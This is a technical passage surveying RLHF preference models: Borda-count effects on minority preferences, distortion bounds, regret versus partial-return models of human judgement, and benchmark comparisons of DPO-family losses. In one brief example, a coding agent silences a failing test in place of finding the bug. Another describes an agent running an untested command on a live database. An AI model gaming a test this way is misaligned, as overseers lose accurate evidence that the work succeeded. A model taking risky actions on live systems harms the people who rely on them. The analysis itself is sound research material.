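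Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count still ranks answers in the same order as average utility if annotators' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. The two orders can differ when opinions vary more about some answers than others. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices removes this information, although it is only a small nuisance to the majority and is very valuable to a minority.

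Underweighting intense preferences is not always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also point out that a Borda count can reward annotators for misreporting their preferences.

### The result depends on which pairs annotators see

When Bradley-Terry is wrong, the mix of pairs in the data can determine which answer ranks first. In the colour example, suppose a developer samples both options in each pair independently from the same distribution. Red then gets a higher reward than blue only if green makes up more than 20% of the samples. The same threshold applies to IPO, because both methods rank an answer by its win rate against the sampled rivals.

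Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO favour the Condorcet winner in every population. For any population with such a winner, some distribution puts it first, but finding one requires information about the preferences. The order stays the same under any sampling distribution if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that the preference between the best and worst of any three answers is at least as strong as the preference between either adjacent pair. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone preferences always have this property. The preferences in the two-group example also have it, so C would come first under any sampling distribution.

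Sampling also affects how concentrated the policy becomes. Developers often generate new pairs from the latest policy and sometimes make that policy the new reference. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer one of two answers, the policy starts from even odds, and β is 0.1. One round of IPO raises the odds of the preferred answer to $e$, about 2.7 to 1. If the developer resets the reference after every round, the odds multiply by $e$ each time and reach about 22,000 to 1 after ten rounds, even though 40% of annotators still prefer the other answer.

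Chen and colleagues simulated such repeated training on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. For each prompt, they compared four answers in pairs, judging each pair on a randomly chosen quality, and obtained 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Updating the reference more fully, sampling more from the current policy or weakening the KL penalty made policies oscillate more in the cyclic cases and collapse towards one answer in the transitive ones. Each simulated policy was a list of four probabilities, so the simulations don't capture any effects of a language model's shared weights.

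### Does one label per pair avoid the problem?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF can break basic voting principles and still succeed in practice because the failures depend on data that developers rarely collect. Usually at most one annotator labels each pair, so every recorded preference is 0% or 100%. They prove that, under this assumption, the reward model gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one, even when preferences among the other answers form cycles.

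When annotators have judged every pair of answers once, an answer's Borda count is its number of wins, so an answer that beats all the others has the highest count.

But this guarantee applies to the winner in the recorded labels, which may not be the winner in the population. Suppose that for each pair of colours, a randomly chosen member of the five-person group provides the label. Blue is the population's clear winner, but it is less likely than red to win both of its comparisons (36% versus 40%). The labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. Typical RLHF data also leave most pairs unjudged.

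When a dataset has several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. With enough annotators, this would rank blue first in the colour example. However, a 51% majority would then count as much as a unanimous one. The method also would not help the small group in the two-group example, because C wins by majority there too.

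### Fitting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards. In one version, the rewards of answer $a$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $s_a$, and the preference probability is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right).$$

If the reward's standard deviation, $s_a$, is the same for every answer $a$, the model is Thurstone's. A large $s_a$ suggests that the answer's reward depends on something missing from the data, such as who judged the answer. Another version of the model estimates a probability for each of several fixed reward values.

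The normal version cannot recover average utility in the two-group example. It predicts that the majority will prefer whichever answer has the higher mean, so it has to give C the highest mean to match the observed majorities. Its main use is to flag answers that receive conflicting judgements.

The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the missing information was which instruction they had followed for each pair. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of adversarial prompts for which a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions score each answer by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution.

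| Reward model, trained on both halves | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed reward values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed reward values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Replacing Bradley-Terry with a distribution alone raised the jailbreak rate. The rate improved because of the cautious scoring rule, which penalises an answer if any substantial part of the data suggests a low reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards, and the conflict in their data was between two instructions rather than two groups of people. A developer who has recorded which instruction applied to each pair can train two reward models and combine them openly. The distributional method is more useful when nobody has recorded the source of the conflict.

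### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case loss. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma(u(x)-u(y)))$, where γ measures how reliably choices follow utility. A method's distortion is the largest possible value, over all populations, of

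$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}.$$

A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the policy can deliver as little as half of what was achievable. If training limits the KL divergence, the numerator is calculated only over policies within the same limit.

Some distortion is unavoidable even with unlimited data. Let γ be 4.6, so that a person chooses a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, or 49 percentage points above an even split. Someone who cares one hundredth as much chooses their preferred answer 51.15% of the time, or 1.15 points above an even split. This is more than one hundredth of 49 because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle. The two answers therefore tie when about 43 people with this mild preference oppose one person with the intense one, even though the single person's preferred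 answer provides 2.3 times as much total utility (1 versus 0.43).

Gölz and colleagues extend this construction to many answers, with every pair evenly split. If each person contributes one comparison, nothing in the data identifies the best answer. No method can then guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\gamma)=\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

which is 2.34 at γ = 4.6 and close to γ/2 when γ is large.

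| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At most $D(\gamma)^2$; at least about γ for large γ | Can grow exponentially with γ |
| Nash learning | $D(\gamma)$ | $D(\gamma)$ |

The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. Suppose that nearly every comparison involves a popular answer $c$, which the starting model almost never produces. The reward then ranks $a$ and $b$ by how often each beats $c$, even though the KL limit means the policy chooses mainly between $a$ and $b$. A tiny minority that loves $b$ can make it beat $c$ more often than $a$ does, even if $a$ has much higher average utility. Nash learning avoids this error because its opponent is under the same KL limit, so $a$ and $b$ compete directly.

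RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the other. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get in the more usual case, where both answers are sampled independently from the starting model.

Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but it won't do better in every population. Without a KL penalty, both Nash learning and reward maximisation always give C in the two-group example, which provides only two thirds of A's average utility.

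### When the policy exaggerates a correct reward

A policy can neglect minority preferences even if the reward represents them perfectly, because a β below 1 exaggerates the annotators' odds, as in the earlier example of two summaries. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this neglect "preference collapse". Setting β to 1 does not fully solve the problem, because the starting model may be biased. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea but the starting model suggests coffee only 20% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 suggests coffee 37% of the time.

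Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The solution is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$ and no longer depends on the starting model, so the ratio of two answers' probabilities equals the Bradley-Terry odds of preferring the first to the second. For language models, the researchers restrict the method to answers that resemble natural language, because a bonus for variety would otherwise also encourage nonsense.

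Preference matching reduced the KL divergence between the trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method optimises a quantity close to this divergence, so the reduction shows that training worked as intended, but not that people preferred the answers.

Matching is a reasonable goal for questions of taste but can be harmful for questions of fact. If 30% of annotators prefer a wrong answer to a correct one, a matching policy gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. It also reproduces any distortion in the reward. In the two-group example, the matching policy gives C 47% of the time, B 32% and A 21%.

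### What a better preference model cannot repair

A general preference model could reproduce every pooled preference in the two-group example, including the 70.5% that Bradley-Terry misses. The developer would still have to decide how to combine the groups' interests, because changing the link function cannot settle that. Majority rule selects C, average utility selects A, and proportional representation would mix the answers.

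Pooled judgements may also contain too little information to pursue a chosen goal. If the small group's utilities were 6, 3 and 0 instead of 12, 6 and 0, C would have the highest average utility instead of A. Yet the pooled share choosing B over A would rise only from 58.5% to 59.4%. Distinguishing these cases by two standard errors takes about 12,000 judgements between A and B. If the developer knew who belonged to the small group, about 90 judgements from its members would be enough.

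Collecting more comparisons from each person, or other kinds of data, could help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many comparisons each person must make before a developer can recover average utility. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also uses the time annotators take to choose, and models stronger preferences as tending to produce faster choices. It assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, which amounts to a common noise scale. *PEBS* (2026) points out that annotators use a 0–100 scale differently, so asking for ratings does not remove the problem of comparing preference strength across people.

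Knowing a user's group also makes it possible to give different groups different answers. In the two-group example, giving C to the large group and A to the small one raises average utility to 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the best single answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap. The method learns one policy that adapts to a user's group memberships, and aims to ensure that no fixed mix of answers would beat that policy within any group. As data accumulate, it matches the bound $D(\gamma)$ for every group. If almost all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

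One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. Training used one comparison simulated from each respondent's ratings, and held-out ratings measured utility directly. The worst-served group got roughly 93% of the utility that its own best fixed mix of coffees would provide (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under Nash learning without group information (1.28). The preferences were real, but the policy chose among only four drinks and involved no language model. A parallel test used six answers to one question, rated by a language model instead of people.

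## Do tasks with many steps need a different preference model?

An annotator who compares two answers to one prompt can see everything being judged. Conversations and agent runs have many steps, and an annotator may see only part of each conversation or run. A preference model for such data must therefore specify both what annotators compare and a link function.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls this total the partial return and proposes that people instead judge by regret, which measures how far each step fell short of the best one available.

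### Two ways to judge a run

Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$. The partial-return model gives the probability of preferring run A to run B as

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in A}r_t-\sum_{t\in B}r_t\Big).$$

For regret, let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward an agent can expect from situation $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest it can expect after taking action $a$ there. Then

$$\text{regret}(A)=\sum_{t\in A}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A)\big).$$

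Each bracket is zero for the best action and positive for any other. If every action has a predictable result, the values of the intermediate situations cancel:

$$\text{regret}(A)=V^*(\text{start})-\Big[\sum_{t\in A}r_t+V^*(\text{end})\Big].$$

Regret therefore takes account of where a run ends up, which partial return ignores.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move and gains 50 at its destination, five moves away, so the best possible total from the start is 45. One run takes two moves towards the destination. Another takes two moves away from it and picks up a coin worth 1 point.

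| | Towards the destination | Away, with the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −1 |
| Value of the final position | 47 | 43 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of being preferred, partial-return model | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being preferred, regret model | 95% | 5% |

Both models use the logistic curve, so changing the link function would not settle this disagreement. A coding agent could face a similar choice between silencing a failing test and spending the same number of steps finding the bug.

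The two models agree if both runs start in the same situation, continue until the task is over, and involve no randomness. The starting values are then equal and the final values are zero, so in both models the preference depends only on the rewards collected.

When outcomes depend on luck, the models can rank even complete runs differently. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 11 or −10 with equal probability, and the safe option gives 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so choosing it has zero regret even when it loses. Choosing the safe option has a regret of 0.5. The regret model therefore slightly favours a losing gamble over the safe option, while the partial-return model strongly favours the safe option. A third model, change in expected return, adds the value of the final position to the rewards but doesn't correct for luck. The choice of model matters if an agent runs an untested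 command on a live database and happens to do no harm, because the regret model penalises the decision while the other two reward the outcome.

### What each kind of label reveals

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels generated by the regret model always identify the best policies. Labels generated by partial return may not.

One reason is that Bradley-Terry leaves the overall level of the rewards arbitrary. This is harmless when a policy chooses one answer to a prompt, but it can reverse the goal of a task whose length depends on what the agent does. If the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, the agent should reach it as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change the partial-return probabilities for equally long excerpts, but the agent now gets 1 per step and should never finish.

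Partial-return labels can also contain too little information if annotators never make mistakes. Such annotators prefer a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss whether the reward for winning is 11 or 9, but the gamble is worth taking only if it is 11. Noisy choices would help, because we could estimate the size of the rewards from how often annotators choose each option.

These theorems assume that labels follow each model exactly. They show which kind of judgement would be more useful to collect, but finding out which kind annotators give requires experiments with people.

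### Which model fits people better?

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare short runs of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and -50 for hitting a sheep, while coins, roadblocks and road surfaces had smaller effects. The researchers first taught participants these rewards as dollar amounts and let them drive the van. After removing people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

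The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average test loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are roughly equivalent to giving the observed choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Neither model looks very accurate, but some of the loss was unavoidable because participants could answer "same", and any model that doesn't allow for ties has a loss of at least 0.69 on that answer.

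A second test supports the idea that people consider more than the rewards collected. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the run that improved the van's position more.

The researchers then learned rewards from training sets of different sizes and calculated the best policy for each reward. With about 180 or more preferences, both preference models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies usually had a slightly higher return. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often, so its main benefit was that it needed fewer labels.

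The partial return model's performance also depended heavily on which runs people compared. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve it. Without that batch, the model produced policies that did worse than moving at random.

Regret is harder to use outside a small game. Calculating it requires the value of the best possible policy, and that value changes whenever training updates the reward. Knox and colleagues approximated it by combining policies they had prepared in advance. The value is much harder to approximate for a language model, which can write almost any reply in almost any conversation.

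### Is the reward model learning an advantage?

In a later paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, ask what happens if people judge by regret but developers assume partial return. Both models fit some function $g$ to the labels:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in A}g(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{t\in B}g(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

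The loss and the code are the same whether people judge by partial return or by regret. In the first case, $g$ estimates the reward. In the second, it estimates the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest.

An advantage includes an action's later consequences, so the agent should choose the action with the highest advantage at each step. An agent that treats the advantage as a reward also adds up advantages over future steps. This does no harm if the estimate is exact, because the best action has an advantage of zero at every step and no sequence of actions can total more than zero.

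Errors in estimating $g$ can make adding it up harmful. If the total around a loop of actions is positive, an agent that maximises the sum will repeat the loop forever. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds with artificial preferences, and the two ways of using $g$ performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, they could predict which would do better from the sign of the highest loop total and whether the best policy would finish the task.

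"Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward" argues that the score learned in RLHF for chatbots may be an advantage rather than a reward. Developers compare single replies and train the policy to maximise the score of each reply separately. This procedure ignores every later turn of the conversation, which is a mistake if the score is a reward but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the value of later turns.

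For example, a user asks for help with an error but doesn't name the program. One reply guesses the program, and another asks which one it is. Annotators may prefer the question because they expect it to lead to better help on the next turn. If so, the question's score partly reflects that expected help.

The choice of interpretation doesn't affect single-answer training, because the policy maximises the same score either way. Adding a KL penalty doesn't change this, because subtracting $V^*(s)$ shifts the scores of all replies to the same conversation history by the same amount.

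The interpretation would matter if a developer added the scores over a whole conversation. Suppose an arbitrary shift gives every reply an extra 0.5. A ten-turn conversation then scores 2.5 more than a five-turn one just because it is longer, so the policy learns to prolong conversations.

Knox and colleagues did not test this argument on language models. It also depends on annotators imagining how well the conversation could go after each reply, which people judging isolated answers may not do. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained language reward models to predict an answer's final score from its opening tokens, but these predictions cover only the rest of that answer, not later turns with a user.

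### Changing the annotators instead

A developer could also keep a convenient preference model and encourage annotators to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught every participant the same rewards and tried to change only how participants used those rewards to choose between runs.

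| Intervention | Fit to partial return | Fit to regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show each run's partial return or regret | Better | Better |
| Teach people to calculate it | Better | Better |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | Better | No significant change |
| Change only the wording of the question | Significant only in some settings | Significant only in some settings |

The improvements in the first three rows all had p-values below 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but p-values do not measure the size of an effect.

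In the first experiment, 39 people saw partial returns, 43 saw regrets and 42 saw neither. The researchers didn't tell people to use the numbers, but their choices still moved towards the preference model based on the number they saw. Rewards learned from those choices generally led to near-optimal policies more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices. Developers can't copy this intervention directly, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward, which they are trying to learn.

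Teaching is more practical, and the second experiment tried it with ten people in each group. Training people to use regret led to better policies, while training them to use partial return produced labels that fitted the partial-return model better but led to comparatively poor policies. One possible reason, based on the earlier theorem, is that partial-return labels can lose information about the size of rewards as people make fewer mistakes. A better fit between annotators and the preference model therefore does not guarantee a better policy.

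Regret training also failed to transfer to a new game with different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired participants. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the preference model than the partial-return group. Annotators of agent runs would have at least as much difficulty, since they would have to judge the best available action in tasks they may not know well.

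### Win probability can favour a different policy

Munos and colleagues' example of two policies showed that the policy with the higher average reward can lose most comparisons even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right. The same conflict arises in tasks with many steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) extends Nash learning to tasks that may continue indefinitely. It compares policies by sampling one step from each policy's long-run behaviour. A policy is optimal if no rival has a positive average margin over it.

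They point out that using Bradley-Terry probabilities for these comparisons generally gives a different optimal policy from maximising the Bradley-Terry reward. For example, one agent does routine work that earns 1 at every step. Another spends nine steps preparing, for no reward, and earns 20 on the tenth. The second agent averages 2 per step, twice as much as the first. But in a comparison of random steps, its chance of winning is

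$$0.1\,\sigma(20-1)+0.9\,\sigma(0-1)\approx 0.34.$$

If the choice is only between these two policies, maximising reward selects preparation, whereas maximising the chance of winning selects routine work because the logistic curve flattens at large differences.

This conflict does not arise for a single prompt without a KL penalty, because the answer with the highest reward is also the most likely to win a comparison. In a task with many steps, an agent may have to accept low rewards now to reach a high one later, and how much that trade is worth depends on which of the two objectives is used.

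The remedy is to fit a margin $M$ with $P=\sigma(M)$ and optimise the margin instead of the probability. For Bradley-Terry data, $M$ is the difference in rewards, so the preparing agent wins by an average of 1. General Preference Optimization similarly uses scores instead of win rates for single answers. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe the problem and remedy in an appendix but do not test how much optimising the margin instead of the probability changes a trained policy.

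Their experiments instead measure how quickly different methods learn to control simulated robots in tasks of up to 2,048 steps. The baseline was an earlier self-play method that gets its preference signal only at the end of a run. One version of their algorithm learned significantly faster than the baseline on seven of 11 standard tasks and slower on one. It also learned faster on both tasks with cyclic preferences. The standard tasks used differences in reward as the margins, so these results do not show whether reward or win probability is the better objective.

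### Should annotators compare whole runs or excerpts?

The human evidence for regret comes from grid games, and the long-term experiments used simulated robots. None of these studies tested regret against partial return on multi-turn dialogue or language-model agents. Colaço Carr and colleagues cite two methods for longer interactions that other researchers tested with neural networks. Shani and colleagues (2024) use preferences between final states, and Wu and colleagues (2026) use preferences at every step. Both methods learn from general pairwise preferences, so they don't address whether annotators judge by partial return or regret.

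A developer could test whether partial return explains annotators' preferences about agents by showing them excerpts from different runs. The developer could estimate the value of each excerpt's final position by restarting the agent from there many times. If annotators preferred excerpts with better final positions even when the agent had collected equal rewards, partial return would be the wrong model. The estimate would depend on the current agent's ability, whereas regret is defined by the best possible continuation.

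Comparing complete runs from the same starting point removes most of the disagreement between the models, which then differ only in how they treat luck. But one choice between two long runs gives little information about which steps were good. When Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged the preference signal over longer stretches, learning got worse in most of their environments. Comparing excerpts could give more detailed feedback, but the developer would then need to know whether annotators had judged the rewards or the decisions.

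## How large is the effect beside other training choices?

An experimenter can measure the effect of a preference model directly by swapping it for another, keeping the prompts and answers the same, and scoring the resulting language model. A few groups have done this, and some also varied the base model, β or the source of the answers in the same study, so readers can roughly compare the sizes of the effects.

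### Choosing by score or by rank

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, compare two rules for how an annotator picks the best answer from a set $S$. One is the multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers. It makes the probability of choosing an answer proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Each step of Plackett-Luce uses the same rule. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, annotators choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the best answer's reward is 5 instead, they choose it 98% of the time.

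A Mallows model has no rewards. It assumes a central ranking of the answers, and a person's own ranking becomes less likely the further it lies from the central one. In the version that Tang and Feng use, the probability of a choice is

$$P(y_i\mid S)=\frac{\phi^{\,d_i}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{|S|-1}},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of answers in $S$ that rank above $y_i$, and φ, between 0 and 1, is larger when people's rankings vary more. At φ = 0.5, annotators choose the three answers 57%, 29% and 14% of the time, however far apart they are in quality. With only two answers, they choose the better one 67% of the time whether it is slightly better or vastly better.

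Fitting this model to comparisons amounts to counting the pairs that the policy orders wrongly. The count has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace it with a smooth curve. Let $t$ again be the winner's log-ratio, $\log\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, minus the loser's. The loss on a pair is then

$$w(x)\,\sigma(-\beta t),\qquad w(x)=-\log\phi(x),$$

with an entropy measure standing in for the unknown weight $w(x)$. DPO's loss on the same pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta t)$. The two losses treat mistakes very differently, as the size of the push on βt shows (with $w$ set to 1).

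| Current value of βt | DPO | Mallows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −3 (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the policy ranks the responses opposite to the label by a wide margin. The Mallows loss gives these pairs almost no weight, which helps if the label is wrong but hurts if it is right.

Tang and Feng sampled five answers to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For pairwise training, they kept the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. Other versions of the training data recorded the best of the five, or the top two in order. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 and against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge for every column except the last.

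| Training | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| DPO, pairs | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Multinomial logit, best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Mallows, best of five | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
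| Multinomial logit, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

The two rows for pairs come closest to isolating the preference model, because both runs used the same comparisons. Switching from DPO to Mallows raised the raw win rate by 8.5 points and lowered the length-adjusted one by 1.9. Both differences are well beyond the standard errors of about 1.7 points for each raw score and 0.3 for each adjusted one. However, those errors account only for the limited number of questions, not for variation between training runs. The raw gain became a loss after adjustment for length, which suggests that training with Mallows led to longer answers. Zhang and colleagues' general preference model produced the same pattern.

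On Arena-Hard, Mallows scored 3.9 points higher than DPO with one judge and 1.5 points higher with the other, but the 95% intervals overlap in both cases. The richer feedback from choices among five answers appeared to help with the older judge, but with the newer one, GPT-5-mini, all four models trained on it scored slightly below plain DPO trained on pairs.

Even in the pairwise comparison, the Mallows loss changes both the choice model and how heavily each prompt is weighted. An ablation with the prompt weight $w(x)$ held constant would separate the two effects. The experiment also can't show which choice model describes people better, because the labels came from a reward model, with no random errors, and the pairs came from opposite ends of the ranking.

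Results on other base models were mixed. With Gemma-2-9B, the Mallows model trained on the top two answers beat pairwise DPO on the raw AlpacaEval score (59.8% to 56.1%) but lost on the adjusted score (55.6% to 58.0%). With Mistral-7B, it gained 17.7 points on the raw score and 6.3 on the adjusted score, but the two methods were nearly equal on Arena-Hard (16.9% and 16.8%).

The way developers present a ranking to the loss can matter as much as the choice of preference model. Tang and Feng split top-two rankings into all the pairs they imply, seven for each prompt, and trained on them with DPO. The resulting model had an adjusted AlpacaEval score of 33.0%, compared with 40.1% for the multinomial logit model, which assigns the same kind of underlying score to each response but uses each ranking as a whole. Training on the pairs also took 11.5 hours instead of 3.5, so some of the gap may come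 from training too long.

### One family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, had earlier put several of the standard losses into one family (a different Tang, and a different method from the self-play one with almost the same name). Every member has the form $\mathbb{E}[f(\beta t)]$ for some function $f$:

- logistic, $f(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, which gives DPO;
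- squared, $f(z)=(z-1)^2$, which gives IPO, up to a factor of 2 in β;
- hinge, $f(z)=\max(0,\,1-z)$, which gives a method called SLiC.

The family also includes the exponential loss, the Savage loss and a truncated version of the squared loss, all borrowed from work on classification.

Early in training $t$ is close to zero, and a Taylor expansion shows what a smooth $f$ does there:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta t)]\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[t]+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[t^2].$$

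The term in $t$ moves probability towards the winners, since $f'(0)$ is negative. The term in $t^2$ pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Their balance depends on β multiplied by $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. This ratio is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, which DPO uses. Near the start of training, DPO with a given β therefore behaves like the squared loss with β/2.

The approximation fails further from the start, where the squared loss has a finite target and the logistic loss does not.

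Tang and colleagues tested the family on summarisation, with a preference model of 11 billion parameters as the gold judge. They trained with each loss at several values of β and two learning rates for 20,000 steps, scoring a checkpoint every 2,000. For every loss, the gold win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell, and the peaks had similar heights and divergences. The β that produced the peak was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and about 10 for most of the others, a wider gap than the early approximation predicts. In a second evaluation, with a prompted PaLM 2 judge and 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well. They conclude that choosing the right β appears to matter more than choosing the loss.

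### Tuning every loss equally

That experiment covered one task and predates most of the current variants. The most thorough comparison since then is by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tested eight losses in the same pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. The table shows each loss at its best setting. GPT-4o judged the summaries from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The Arena-Hard scores are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback.

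| Loss | Type | Summarisation win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

Comparing DPO with IPO gives the most direct test of the link function, because the two methods differ in little else. After tuning, their scores were 0.2 points apart on summarisation and 0.1 on Arena-Hard. SimPO and ORPO keep the logistic curve but change its input. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and ORPO uses the odds of producing the answer. Both scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, but each score has a 95% interval of nearly 2 points either way, and the intervals of the four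 pairwise losses overlap. On summarisation, the standard error with 500 examples is about 1.3 points, so only ASFT differs clearly from the other methods.

The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses is larger. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise losses averaged 20.1% and the pointwise losses 15.3%. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down separately, much as Sun and colleagues' classifier labels single answers. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, the pairwise-pointwise division gave the most extreme result on every metric for the 8-billion-parameter model (p = 0.014). Mistral-7B showed the same division, but the results were mixed for the 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback.

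Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity. Adding the same amount to both scores on a prompt changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one, so pointwise training keeps shifting scores on prompts where the order is already right. The difference appears on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and learns little with either kind of loss on very hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that pointwise losses did better than pairwise ones for small reward models with noisy labels, so the advantage of pairwise losses may not extend beyond training a policy directly on fixed pairs.

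Each score is the best of at least 24 settings, which inflates the results for every method. The division between the two types remained when the researchers averaged each loss's three best settings on AlpacaEval. It was less clear at matched distance from the starting model, where pairwise losses scored higher but the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Twenty losses on one maths task

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared more losses with less tuning. In the main test, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, using DPO and 19 other losses, with five runs for each. No loss was significantly better than DPO, and Li estimates that the choice of loss changes accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

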